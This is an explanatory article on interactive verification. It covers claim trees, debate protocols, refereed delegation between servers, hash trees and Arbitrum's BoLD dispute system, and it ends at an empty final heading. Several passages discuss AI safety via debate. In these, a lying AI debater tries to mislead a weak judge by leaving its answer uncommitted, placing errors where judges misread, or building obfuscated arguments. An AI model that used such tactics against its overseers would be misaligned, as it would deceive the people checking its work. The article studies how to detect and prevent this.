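# Settling a whole tree of claims by following one disputed branch to a single check

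## How following one disputed branch can settle a whole tree

Interactive verification is used when one party has done a large piece of work and another, with far less time or computing power, must decide whether to accept the result. This happens often in computing. A company may rent a server to run a program it cannot run itself. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, may need the output of a calculation too long for each of them to repeat. A person may receive an answer from an AI system with an argument too long to read. Researchers have proposed much the same procedure for all of these settings: split the result into smaller claims, let an opponent follow a disputed claim down through its parts, and have the weak party check only the last and smallest part.

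The work is organized as a claim tree. The root is the top-level claim, and its children are the subclaims that support it. Those are supported by further subclaims, down to the leaves, which are small enough to check directly. All parties agree beforehand on an aggregation rule for computing each parent's answer from its children's answers. The rule may be addition, a majority vote, or AND, under which a claim holds only if all its subclaims hold.

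The claimant (often called Alice, or the prover) asserts the top-level answer and the answers below it. The challenger (often called Bob) disputes an answer and picks which subclaim to look at next. The judge is the weak verifier, a person or a small program, and makes the final check. A commitment is anything that fixes the claimant's answers before the claimant learns which branch the challenger will pick. The descent moves from a disputed claim to one of its disputed subclaims, level by level, until it reaches a leaf.

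Sequential work also fits the scheme. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed supervising AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge. They point out that a long chain of steps becomes a shallow tree once the claimant states the result at the halfway point. Each half becomes a separate claim, which the claimant can halve again.

### A wrong parent has a wrong child

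The procedure rests on a short lemma, which can be proved from the definitions in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a claim has q subclaims. Let g be the list of correct answers to the subclaims, and z the list of answers the claimant states. The aggregation rule M turns a list of answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim. A decomposition is valid if M(g) is the correct answer to the claim. Validity doesn't constrain M when some of the subclaim answers are wrong, so M may then return a wrong answer or, by luck, the right one.

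Suppose that the decomposition is valid and that the claimant's answer for the parent equals M(z) but is wrong. Then z and g differ in at least one place, so the claimant has given a wrong answer to at least one child. If z and g were the same list, M(z) would equal M(g), which is correct, so the claimant's answer for the parent would be correct too.

The same reasoning applies to the wrong child, which is the parent at the next level down. Suppose the root answer is wrong and the challenger picks a wrong child every time. Then at each level, either the claimant has already given child answers that do not agree with their parent, or the claimant is defending a wrong answer. This is true at the root by assumption, and by the lemma, if it is true at one level, it is true at the next. A leaf has no children, so if the child answers have agreed with their parents all the way down, the judge checks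 the leaf and sees that the claimant's answer is wrong.

In a tree of depth d where each claim has q subclaims, following one disputed branch takes d moves and one check at the end. Li and colleagues note that a judge who visits every leaf needs q^d checks. With ten subclaims per claim and a depth of six, visiting every leaf takes a million checks, while following one branch takes six moves and one check.

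### Eight numbers

Suppose the leaves are the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, and the aggregation rule is addition. The numbers sum to 31, but the claimant says they sum to 32.

| Part of the list | True sum | Claimant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| All eight numbers | 31 | 32 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 5, 9, 2, 6 | 22 | 23 |
| 5, 9 | 14 | 14 |
| 2, 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 |

The challenger disputes 32, so the claimant must give a sum for each half. The claimant commits to 9 and 23, which add up to 32 as they should. The challenger knows that the second half sums to 22 and picks that half. The claimant commits to 14 and 9 for the two pairs in it. The first pair's sum is right, so the challenger picks the second pair, and the claimant commits to 2 and 7. The challenger disputes the 7. The judge reads the last leaf, finds a 6, and rejects the claim.

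The claimant could have hidden the extra 1 elsewhere, for instance by saying 10 and 22 at the first step. The challenger would then have gone left, and the dispute would have ended at a different leaf. As long as the stated sums agree with one another, at least one of the two sums at each step must be too high, and the challenger follows that branch.

The judge could also have found the error by reading all eight leaves and adding them up, which takes eight looks and seven additions. The descent saves the judge effort, and it saves more as the tree grows. The challenger still had to know that the second half sums to 22, and the obvious way to know that is to add the numbers. Irving and colleagues apply the same descent to counting the primes below 2^n. The claimant states the total and the count in each half of the range, the challenger names a half where the count is false, and after n halvings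 a single number remains. The judge adds and subtracts along the way but tests only that last number for primality, whereas going through the range directly would mean testing 2^n numbers.

A judge without a challenger can still check claims at random. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organizer deciding whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organizer checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J. This random leaf audit is a natural baseline for the descent. Suppose the claimant lists eight leaf values as 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 7, and someone has confirmed that they add up to 32, but one of the values is wrong. Checking one random leaf finds the error one time in eight, checking four different leaves finds it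 half the time, and only checking all eight is certain to find it. If one leaf in a million is wrong, one random check has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, while a descent by halves reaches it in 20 moves.

A random audit needs no opponent, and its chance of success rises with the number of wrong leaves. The descent does better than an audit only because the challenger can tell which half is wrong. In the example, one child is wrong at every level, so a challenger who chose by coin flip would have to guess correctly three times in a row. That happens one time in eight, which is no better than a random audit.

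### Without commitment

Now suppose the claimant can see which half the challenger picks before settling on its answers. The claimant again says the total is 32. If the challenger picks the second half, the claimant says 22 for that half and 10 for the first. If the challenger picks the first half, the claimant says 9 for that half and 23 for the second. Both pairs add up to 32, and in each case the chosen half is correct down to its last leaf because the extra 1 is in the other half. The judge therefore checks one leaf, finds it correct, and accepts a false total.

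This case does not contradict the lemma, because the list z it would apply to did not exist when the choice was made and had only been promised for later. For the sums above, it is enough for the claimant to fix both child answers at each level before the challenger chooses between them. The claimant need not write out the whole tree at the start, because the true sum of a branch does not depend on how the dispute reached it.

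Irving and colleagues measured the effect of making a debater commit to an answer in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw an image and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw only those pixels. One agent argued for the correct digit and the other tried to mislead the judge. With six pixels revealed, the honest agent won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar could leave the digit open and win with any wrong guess by the judge. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. Having to commit to an answer made lying considerably harder, but the game has no tree of stated subclaims, so the experiment bears only on fixing the top-level answer.

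### Checking that the levels agree

Commitment alone is not enough, because the lemma also assumes that the parent's answer agrees with the child answers. If a claimant answers 32 and then correctly gives 9 and 22 for the two halves, checking either half will reveal no error. Someone also has to add the child answers and see that they make 31, not 32.

The judge can do this itself at every level, as in the prime-counting example. For the eight numbers, that takes three small additions. The judge can skip these if the challenger is allowed, at each level, to object to the step instead of picking a child. For example, if the challenger says that 9 and 22 do not make 32, the judge does that one addition and the dispute is over. If the objection is false, the challenger loses. The judge therefore makes only one local check in each dispute, either of a leaf or of one application of the aggregation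 rule.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much the judge still has to read. In one of their protocols, the claimant writes down the value of every gate in a logic circuit, and the challenger names a gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) bits to learn which gate the challenger means and three more for its two inputs and output, so in a large circuit almost all the bits are used to identify the gate.

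They also show that no protocol of this kind can do much better. A deterministic judge that reads k bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, can read at most 2^k different positions across all possible disputes. If the correct answer depends on every one of n input bits, the judge must be able to reach each of them, so k is at least log₂(n). For an input of a million bits, that is about 20. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and they count only the bits the judge reads, not the time the claimant and the challenger spend.

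### What the verdict covers

This argument assumes that the decomposition is valid, the judge checks correctly, and the claimant commits to its answers in time. If the root answer is wrong, the challenger can choose branches that lead to a failed check, whatever the claimant says further down. If the root answer is right, a claimant who answers truthfully at every node will pass the check whichever branches the challenger chooses. The root answer is therefore right if and only if the claimant can answer in a way that no challenger can defeat. A passed check is as good a reason to accept the root answer as reading every leaf, provided that the challenger would have found a wrong branch if there were one.

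The equivalence applies only to the root. Suppose the claimant gives the correct total, 31, but wrong sums for the two halves, 10 and 21. Each is off by one, and the errors cancel. A challenger who has also computed 31 has no reason to dispute the total, so the false sums stand. Anyone who later takes 10 as the sum of the first four numbers will carry the error forward. With other aggregation rules, the errors don't need to cancel. Under a majority vote of 99 subclaims, for example, a claimant can be wrong about several of them and still have the right result. To certify an inner node, the parties have to treat it as the root of a separate dispute.

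In the same example, a challenger who cares only about winning, not whether the total is right, could descend into the false 10 and arrive at a false leaf. The claimant would then lose even though its top-level answer was correct. A failed check therefore proves that the claimant said something false along the path, but it doesn't prove the root wrong. To be safe, the claimant must be right at every node the challenger might visit. Li and colleagues include this requirement in their guarantee for honest claimants, who must be able to solve every subproblem in the tree as well as the original problem. This can be difficult for a hard problem with many parts.

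### Five conditions

The guarantee depends on the following conditions. Protocols that use a descent differ mainly in how they try to meet these conditions and which ones they assume.

- The claimant fixes its answers before it learns which branch the challenger will pick. A public record can do this, and so can a hash commitment, a short string computed from the answers that would no longer match if they changed. AI systems allow a further method. In an interview with Filan (2021), Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, describes saving a copy of a debater from an earlier point in the debate and putting questions to it. The copy does not know what has happened since, so it cannot adjust its story to suit.

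- The decomposition is valid. Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that counts as true if a majority of the published papers in its field are correct and support it. If that is a poor test of the claim, every leaf may be right and the root still wrong, and no descent will reveal it. They therefore ask that people be able to verify easily that a decomposition is sound, and they let the aggregation rule reject any that is too hard to verify, even if it happens to be correct.

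- The challenger can pick a wrong child. The lemma says that one exists, which does not help anyone to find it. For a sum of eight numbers the challenger can add them up. In general, Li and colleagues warn, finding the flawed subproblem may take far more computation than creating it did, and a claimant can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can locate with the computing power it has.

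- The judge gets the leaf right. The whole verdict hangs on one look, so there are no other looks to outvote a mistake. A good average record is weak protection, because the claimant decides where to put its error and will prefer a leaf that the judge tends to misread. Zhang and colleagues allow for human mistakes in their model, and they cite experiments in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. A small program is a safer judge where the leaves permit one. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, use the Ethereum blockchain as the judge in their TrueBit system for outsourced computation, and they trust it only with very small computations.

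- The challenger is willing to object. Silence normally counts in the claimant's favour. In a protocol analysed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), for example, the claimant reports a probability for each step of a computation and wins by default if the challenger never intervenes. Barnes makes the corresponding point about debate: a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent was really raising the relevant criticisms.

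It is hard to get strangers to check claims when they have to pay for their own computing. Teutsch and Reitwießner think it unrealistic to assume that a large public system will always have at least one honest and diligent volunteer, so they consider paying checkers. Paying people to check attracts participants but gives them no reason to check properly. Paying only for errors found gives them a reason, but if claimants are nearly always right, there are few errors to find and the checkers leave. Their system, TrueBit, therefore rewards checkers for finding errors and also plants some. At random times, it requires a claimant to submit a wrong answer, pays the claimant for doing so, and would penalise the claimant for submitting the right one. This works only if nobody can tell in advance which errors are planted, since a checker who could would collect those rewards and ignore everything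 else. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the lure of the planted errors the Achilles' heel of their system.

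## Refereed delegation: two servers disagree about a program's result

A client that gives the same program to two servers doesn't need a separate challenger, because each server can challenge the other's result. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, considered a weak client that sends a program to several cloud servers and must get the correct result as long as one of them is honest. If all the servers return the same result, the client accepts it, because the honest server is among them. If two results differ, at least one server is wrong, and the client acts as referee to find out which. They call this refereed delegation of computation.

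The client doesn't need to know which server is honest, only that at least one is. It doesn't count votes, because four compromised servers would outvote one honest one. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) describes a system of this kind and defends the assumption that at least one server is honest. It argues that nobody would hire an operator they believed to be dishonest, so the danger is that someone breaks into a server or coerces its operator, which is unlikely to happen to all of several independent operators. The assumption gives no protection against a fault that all the servers share, such as a bug in software they all run.

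The model comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz introduced the refereed game, in which an efficient referee exchanges private messages with two provers of unlimited computing power, one arguing that the answer to a question is yes and the other that it is no. According to *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014), Feige and Kilian showed that one round of messages settles exactly the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Polynomially many rounds settle exactly the problems it can solve in exponential time. Feige and Kilian proved that such a game can settle any exponential-time problem, and Koller and Megiddo proved the converse, according to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*. Halving suggests why so few rounds can be enough, since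 n halvings narrow a run of 2^n steps to one. Feige and Kilian used algebraic methods instead, and their provers may need far more computing power than any real server has. The protocol of Canetti, Riva and Rothblum works with ordinary servers.

### Halving the run

In this example, a program runs for 2^20 (1,048,576) steps. The machine's state is the contents of its memory and registers, including its place in the program. A fixed rule computes each state from the one before. State 0 contains the program's input, which the client and both servers know, so the servers agree on that state. They disagree on state 1,048,576, which contains the result.

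The client asks both servers for state 524,288. If they agree on it, the client turns to the second half of the run, and if they disagree, to the first half. In either case it now has a shorter interval, and the servers still agree on the state at its start and disagree on the state at its end. The client asks for the state in the middle of that interval and continues in the same way. Suppose the servers agree on every state up to 700,000 and on none after it:

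| Round | Interval | State requested | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,048,576 | 524,288 | agree |
| 2 | 524,288 to 1,048,576 | 786,432 | disagree |
| 3 | 524,288 to 786,432 | 655,360 | agree |
| 4 | 655,360 to 786,432 | 720,896 | disagree |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 20 | 700,000 to 700,002 | 700,001 | disagree |

After 20 rounds, the interval contains a single step, from state 700,000 to state 700,001. The client runs that step itself, starting from the state the servers agree on, and compares the result with their two answers. A dishonest server gains nothing by inventing states as it goes, because its answer at each midpoint only determines whether the dispute moves to the later half, if it matches the honest server's answer, or to the earlier half, if it doesn't.

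This is the descent through a claim tree, with each server as the claimant for its own result and the challenger of the other's. In the eight-number example, the challenger had to know which half was wrong. Here the client finds the half to examine by comparing the servers' answers, and the honest server needs to know only what happened when it ran the program.

The run has to be exactly reproducible, or two honest servers could disagree, and ensuring this takes special care with neural network arithmetic. The run's length need not be a power of two. In *Dave* (2024), a protocol for disputes on blockchains, a program that finishes early stays in its final state for the remaining steps. The number of rounds can also be adjusted by changing how many states the claimant reports in each. Teutsch and Reitwießner have the claimant report c states per round, so the search takes log t / log c rounds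 for a run of t steps. With 32 states per round, a run of 2^20 steps takes four rounds, but the claimant has to report 128 states instead of 20.

### Hash trees

A machine's state can fill gigabytes, which is too much for a weak client to receive even once, so in each round the servers send a hash of the state instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, such as 32 bytes, and always gives the same string for the same data. If the two hashes match, the client treats the states as equal.

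For the last step, the client also needs some of the state's contents and must be able to check that they match the hash. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets it do this without the whole memory, which it would need if the server had hashed the memory in one piece. The server hashes each memory cell separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. It sends the client only the root.

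Suppose the memory has eight cells and the client needs to see cell 6. The server sends the contents of cell 6, the hash of cell 5, the hash covering cells 7 and 8, and the hash covering cells 1 to 4. The client hashes cell 6 and combines the result with the hash of cell 5 to get the hash for cells 5 and 6. Combining that with the hash for cells 7 and 8 gives the hash for cells 5 to 8, and combining that with the hash for cells 1 to 4 gives the root. If this matches the root the server sent earlier, the client accepts the contents. Each doubling of the memory adds one hash, so opening one cell out of 2^30, about a billion, takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

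The client can use the same hashes to compute the new root after cell 6 changes, by replacing the cell's contents and repeating the three combinations. A single machine instruction reads and writes only a small, fixed number of cells, so a referee can check it from a log of those reads and writes, as in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022). In the example above, the client starts from the agreed root for state 700,000, checks the cells that the instruction reads, carries out the instruction, and updates the cells that it changes. This gives the client the correct root for state 700,001 without seeing the rest of the memory.

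There are more possible memories than 32-byte hashes, so some different memories must have the same hash. The protocol assumes that nobody can find such a collision in practice. A server that could find one might commit to a root and later open the same cell with either of two values. Two servers might also appear to agree on a state when they had computed different ones. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an attacker who computes for time t finds a collision with probability at most t²/2^n, where n is a security parameter the designer can raise. For n = 256, an attacker who computes for 2^80 units of time has a chance of at most 2^-96.

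In *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the journal version of their work, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum show that the protocol works with any family of collision-resistant hash functions. They describe it for a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer, and adapt it to the x86 processors found in most PCs. Their prototype, Quin, handles Windows programs, and they tested it on live cloud servers. They also give a one-round protocol whose guarantee doesn't depend on limits to the servers' computing power, but it covers only a class of computations that can run very quickly in parallel.

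### The first disagreement and the first error

The search looks for a disagreement between the servers, which need not be where either of them first went wrong. Suppose a program starts at 0 and adds 3 in each of eight steps. Server A runs it correctly, and server B makes three errors:

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 |
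| Server B | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 22 | 25 |

The client asks for state 4 and gets 12 from both servers, so it moves to the second half. The servers agree on 18 for state 6 and disagree on state 7. The client adds 3 to 18, gets 21, and rejects server B's result. Server B first went wrong at state 2, but a later error happened to cancel that one out. The client didn't need to look at state 2, since one error is enough to reject the result.

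The search ends at a step where both servers report the same starting state but different next states. The program allows only one next state, so at least one server is wrong at that step. If one server is honest, the shared starting state is correct, because the honest server reported it. The honest server therefore passes the check and the other fails it.

If neither server is honest, the state they agree on may be wrong. Suppose both servers give the value 7 for state 2. Server A then adds correctly and finishes at 25, while server B makes another mistake at state 7 and finishes at 26. The search ends at state 7, where the client adds 3 to 19, finds that server A is right about this step, and accepts 25. The true result is 24. Both servers made the same error before they disagreed, so comparing their states cannot reveal it.

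Halving finds the first disagreement only if the servers never agree again after it. A designer can ensure this by having the servers hash the whole history up to a given point instead of the state at that point, because once two histories differ, all their continuations differ too.

### Disputes in VerSum

VerSum uses histories in this way. Van den Hooff and colleagues designed it for devices that lack the resources to process the Bitcoin blockchain. Their main example is a program that finds which payments recorded on the blockchain are still unspent. As a server runs the program, it keeps a list of every function call and return value.

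They illustrate the list with three small functions: F(x) = G(x) + H(x), G(x) = 2 × H(2x) and H(x) = x + 1. The history of F(5) begins with calls to F(5), G(5) and H(10), and the fourth entry records that H(10) returned 11. Suppose two servers agree on these four entries and differ on the fifth. The client finds the innermost call that has not yet returned, which is G(5), and doubles the 11 from the agreed history, so the fifth entry must record that G(5) returned 22. The client doesn't have to run H for this check, even if H takes hours to run.

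When two servers disagree, the client uses binary search to find the longest prefix on which their histories agree. It then asks for a proof of the next entry. If the correct entry matches one server's version, the other server is wrong. If it matches neither, the client rejects both. The client also treats a server as wrong if it stops answering or sends a malformed answer. With more than two servers, the client settles disputes between pairs until it has the result.

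The researchers ran the program on 14 GB of Bitcoin data from January 2014, about 30 million transactions. The history had 195 million entries, so a dispute over it would take about 28 halvings. The client allows at most 60. From the speeds they measured, the researchers estimated that a whole dispute between two servers would take under a second if the data is already in memory, where a server answers about 87 halving queries a second. If the server has to fetch the data from disk, it answers about nine a second, and 60 halvings would take around seven seconds.

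Each answer in the search is a single 32-byte hash, so 28 rounds with two servers add up to less than 2 KB. The proof of the disputed entry is 10 to 600 KB. Almost all of the data in VerSum goes into the final check, because the function may have to process a block of several thousand transactions, whereas almost everything the judge read in the circuit protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues served to locate the disputed gate.

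These quick answers require a lot of preparation. The server needed 25 hours for the first run and 365 GB of disk space, because it keeps every intermediate result. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum assume no such preparation, and under their protocol a dispute can take as long as the whole computation. VerSum's servers can reuse an old history when the blockchain grows. Adding a new block took 1.12 seconds on average, and Bitcoin produces one about every ten minutes. In Quin, a slight change to the input changes the whole run, and the server has to start again.

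### Two self-interested servers

If all the servers are self-interested, there may be no honest one. This worry led Teutsch and Reitwießner to pay checkers for finding errors. Paying two servers whenever their results match doesn't solve the problem, since both could skip the work and report zero.

Kong and colleagues set the payments to prevent this kind of collusion. They assume that each server maximizes its payment minus its computing costs. In their scheme, the minimal refereed mechanism, each server privately reports its result, the number of steps, and the root of a hash tree over the entire run. If the reports match, the client pays each server the cost of the run plus a margin. If they differ, the client runs a search much like the one above and pays a large reward to any server that passes and nothing to one that fails.

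Suppose the run costs 100 units, answering the client's questions in a dispute costs 1, and the margin is 20. If the servers' reports match, each server earns 120. If they differ, the server that wins the dispute earns twice the sum of the two costs and the margin, or 242.

- If both servers do the work, each keeps 20 after costs. A server that stops working will almost certainly fail the check and receive nothing.

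- If both send the same made-up report, each keeps the full 120. Either of them could instead run the program and report the truth, which would bring in 242 at a cost of 101 and leave it with 141.

- If they send different made-up reports, the client may well declare a liar the winner, but it will almost never declare two winners. One of the servers can therefore expect no more than about 121, and it too would be better off with the 141 that honesty brings.

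Kong and colleagues prove that with a long enough hash and a suitable margin, both servers report truthfully in every Nash equilibrium (a situation in which neither server could gain by changing only its own strategy). The client then only has to compare two reports and never pays the reward. Kong and colleagues argue that TrueBit lacks this property and that self-interested parties there would occasionally skip the task and report at random.

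A lazy server could guess a yes-or-no result correctly half the time, but it has practically no chance of guessing the hash root in the report, which is a hash of the whole run. Collision resistance isn't enough to prove this, so Kong and colleagues treat the hash function as a random oracle, whose output nobody can know without computing it. Building the hash tree also multiplies the servers' work by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the memory used, and the client has to pay both servers for it. A client with many programs can save almost half by giving most of them to only one server.

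The servers may talk to each other, but the result assumes they cannot make binding agreements. In the example, two colluding servers earn 240 between them, while an honest server and a lying one earn 141. If the servers could sign an enforceable contract to share their earnings, they would both earn more by colluding.

### Choosing between two black-box models

Refereed delegation needs a program that the client could in principle follow step by step. There is no such program for choosing between two AI models that predict how proteins interact, because the right answers come from expensive laboratory experiments. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends the approach to this case. Two provers, one of them honest, help the client find the model with fewer errors. The client can query the models but can't see how they work, and it looks up only one correct answer itself,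 which in the protein example means a single experiment.

Two good models may give the same prediction on almost every input. If they differ on 1,000 of 2^40 possible inputs, a client testing random inputs will find a difference about once in a billion tries. The client can tell which model is better only from the inputs on which they differ, so it needs a random sample of those inputs. A dishonest prover might instead choose inputs that favour one model.

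To prevent this, the client puts all possible inputs in a fixed order, picks a random position among those on which the models differ, and asks the provers which input is there. The client can check the answer if it knows how many differing inputs come earlier. That number is a sum over the huge set of possible inputs, counting 1 where the models differ and 0 elsewhere. The provers establish it by the same descent as for the eight numbers, which for 2^d inputs takes d halvings and one direct check by the client. One prover states the sums and the other disputes them, then they swap roles and repeat.

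Each prover now reports what it claims is the correct answer for each input in the sample. If they disagree on any, the client has the experiment done for one disputed input and accepts the remaining answers from the prover that was right. One experiment is enough because it exposes the dishonest prover, and by assumption the other is honest.

With high probability, the chosen model's error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, and the client's sample grows in proportion to 1/ε² as ε shrinks. If some errors are worse than others, the factor becomes 3 + ε. Canetti and colleagues suspect that such protocols also work when both provers are self-interested and want opposite outcomes. They note that one of the 2013 delegation protocols is in commercial use with competing provers that have a financial incentive to tell the truth. This is encouraging, but that protocol checks programs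 and doesn't compare models.

The honest prover may have far more work to do than in refereed delegation, where it had to run one program and keep or recompute the states. To count the inputs on which two unfamiliar models differ, it may have to try all 2^d possible inputs, which is about a trillion for d = 40 and infeasible for d = 300. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general protocol with this kind of guarantee can avoid exponential work when the models are black boxes. Giving the provers the models' code doesn't help either, assuming that certain well-known logic problems are as hard as most researchers believe. The provers can work efficiently in special cases, for example if each model depends on only a few input bits and everyone knows which ones.

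## Arbitrum's dispute protocol: many parties and deadlines

In refereed delegation, the client chooses its servers and referees their dispute itself, but a public blockchain has to settle disputes among strangers, and anyone may join. In an optimistic rollup, a second network executes transactions and posts the results to a main blockchain such as Ethereum, which doesn't check them. The results stand unless someone disputes them before a deadline.

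Arbitrum One is an optimistic rollup on Ethereum, where its transactions are recorded so that anyone can re-execute them. According to Arbitrum's documentation, a validator (someone who re-executes the transactions) posts an assertion of the network's current state about every hour. A smart contract (a program that runs on Ethereum) confirms the assertion if nobody posts a conflicting one within about a week. Users can then withdraw the funds they hold in the asserted state. An attacker whose false assertion went unopposed could withdraw other people's money.

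In *BoLD*, Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) describe the protocol that now settles these disputes. They work at Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. BoLD is short for Bounded Liquidity Delay and refers to the limit on how long a dispute can hold up withdrawals. The protocol assumes that Ethereum eventually processes every transaction correctly and that at least one honest party takes part.

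### From a disputed block to one instruction

Suppose an attacker posts a false assertion covering 1,024 blocks (batches of transactions). Ana, who runs a validator, gets a different result and posts her own assertion. Both also post the root of a hash tree over the states after each block.

The two sides then halve their histories as the two servers did, and after ten rounds a single block remains, say block 700. The sides agree on the state before that block and disagree on the state after it.

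Executing one block can take a vast number of machine instructions, so the two sides commit to a new history covering only block 700, with one state for each large group of instructions. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* calls this the big-step challenge. The two sides halve this history until they isolate one group. They then commit to a third history, with a state for every instruction in that group, and halve it until they reach a single instruction.

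Ana now submits a one-step proof containing the parts of the state that the instruction reads and the hashes that authenticate them. Ethereum executes the instruction, and the result matches the next state in Ana's history. The attacker cannot produce a valid proof for the next state in his history.

| Level | What the history contains | Deposit on Arbitrum One |
|---|---|---|
| Block | the state after each block | 3,600 ETH |
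| Big step | the state after each large group of instructions in one block | 555 ETH |
| Small step | the state after each instruction in one group | 79 ETH |

Dividing a dispute into levels reduces the amount of hashing validators have to do. According to the documentation, the largest possible dispute has 2^69 steps, about 590 billion billion, which is too many states for anyone to hash. If the three levels were equal in size, each history would have 2^23 entries, or about eight million, and the dispute would still take 69 halvings. According to Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ*, the most demanding part of the hashing takes about two and a half hours on a rented server and costs around $2.50.

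### Committing to the whole history

Arbitrum's earlier protocol, which Alvarez and colleagues call Arbitrum Classic, dates from 2020. It required a party to commit only to the end state at first, and to state the midpoints later, as the dispute reached them. This is enough to catch a liar, but it lets someone who posted the right end state lose on purpose.

The program in the earlier example starts at 0 and adds 3 in each of eight steps, so the correct result is 24. A saboteur posts 24, and an accomplice challenges it. When the saboteur has to give the state after four steps, he says 13 instead of 12 and defends that false midpoint until he fails the final check. Ana also believes the result is 24, but she can't rely on his deposit to defend it. Under the earlier protocol, each honest party therefore had to post its own deposit.

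Under BoLD, the saboteur has to post a hash root over the whole list 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24. If he later gives 13 for the fourth entry, it won't match the root. If he puts 13 in the list from the start, his root differs from Ana's, and everyone can see that their claims differ. Alvarez and colleagues explain that a party that posts a correct history has only one feasible move each time the protocol splits it, and that move is also correct.

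Honest parties can therefore defend the same claim without trusting each other or even communicating. If Ana posts the correct history and then loses her connection, any other honest validator can make the next move, because both have computed the same list of states. Even if Ana was secretly working for the attacker, her correct commitment is just as useful to the defence.

### Delay attacks

An attacker can also cause delays by losing disputes on purpose. Arbitrum Classic settled disputes between pairs of parties and gave each party a clock, as in chess. The version in use allowed each party to take part in only one dispute at a time. Suppose an attacker controls ten accounts, nine with deposits on the correct assertion and one with a deposit on a false one. If he can also influence the order of transactions, he can have the account backing the false assertion face his other nine accounts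 first. Those nine use up as much time as they can and then lose, and an honest party gets its turn only after that.

With N accounts, this attack lasts about 2N challenge periods, where a challenge period is the time the clocks allow. Ten accounts and a one-week challenge period would delay withdrawals for about 20 weeks and cost ten deposits. Running all the disputes at once would have prevented the queue, but 20 honest parties and ten attackers could then have had 200 disputes. Arbitrum instead limited participation to an approved list of a little over ten well-known parties.

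BoLD settles disputes between claims, so defenders can answer every false assertion at once. Each claim, including the smaller ones that result from halving, has a timer that runs while the claim has no rival. The contract combines these timers, and an assertion wins once its combined unopposed time reaches a full challenge period. An attacker who stops responding only lets the honest side's timer run.

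The challenge period has to be long because an attacker may be able to keep other people's transactions off Ethereum for a while. Alvarez and colleagues allow a total of about a week (C) for such censorship, plus several hours (D) for the moves. A dispute ends within 2(C + D), however many accounts the attacker has.

In Arbitrum's documentation, the challenge period is about 6.4 days, often rounded to seven. A validator has one period to raise a dispute, and the parties have another to settle it. Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction* adds two days for the Security Council, a committee with emergency powers, to step in, plus a small margin for computation, for a total of just under 15 days. The often-quoted worst case of 14 days is two challenge periods rounded to seven days each.

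BoLD settles disputes quickly, but defenders pay Ethereum fees that grow in proportion to the number of false assertions. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, the design behind the Cartesi rollup, pairs off the assertions in a knockout tournament. Fees then grow only with the logarithm of the number of assertions, but each round adds time. For eight false assertions, Alvarez and colleagues calculate a worst case of two weeks for BoLD and five weeks for a tournament with one level. They estimate that a tournament with two levels could last 16 weeks, but they are assessing a rival's design and had to fill in parts of the two-level version themselves.

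### The price of a claim

If claims were free, an attacker could post false ones indefinitely, so each side must put down a deposit at every level. The loser forfeits its deposits, and the winner gets its own back. One dispute fought through all three levels requires 4,234 ETH in deposits, or about $10.8 million at the ETH price the documentation uses.

The documentation bases the top-level deposit on the harm a delay would do. In October 2024, users had about $3.4 billion in Arbitrum One. If they could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, a week's delay would have cost them about $3.3 million in total. The deposit of 3,600 ETH was worth roughly $9 million, so an attacker would have lost more than twice as much as the users.

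The lower deposits limit what an attacker can force the defenders to spend. For each additional false assertion, the attacker deposits 3,600 ETH and can make the defenders deposit another 555 ETH at the next level, a ratio of about 6.5 to 1. The documentation gives a ratio of 6.46 after allowing for high transaction fees. A much higher ratio would protect the defenders better, but it would make opening a dispute far more expensive, since a ratio of 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ETH.

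The FAQ is inconsistent on these figures. One answer gives a ratio of 10 and challenge deposits of 1,110 ETH, while another gives deposits of 555 and 79 ETH. A funding request on Tally, a site where Arbitrum's token holders vote, used deposits of 3,600, 555 and 79 ETH, and the current documentation still lists those amounts.

Arbitrum gives defenders only 1% of an attacker's confiscated deposits and sends the rest to its treasury. If defenders received everything, an attacker could post a false assertion, pay for its defeat himself, and recover his losses after delaying everyone's withdrawals.

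### The record since launch

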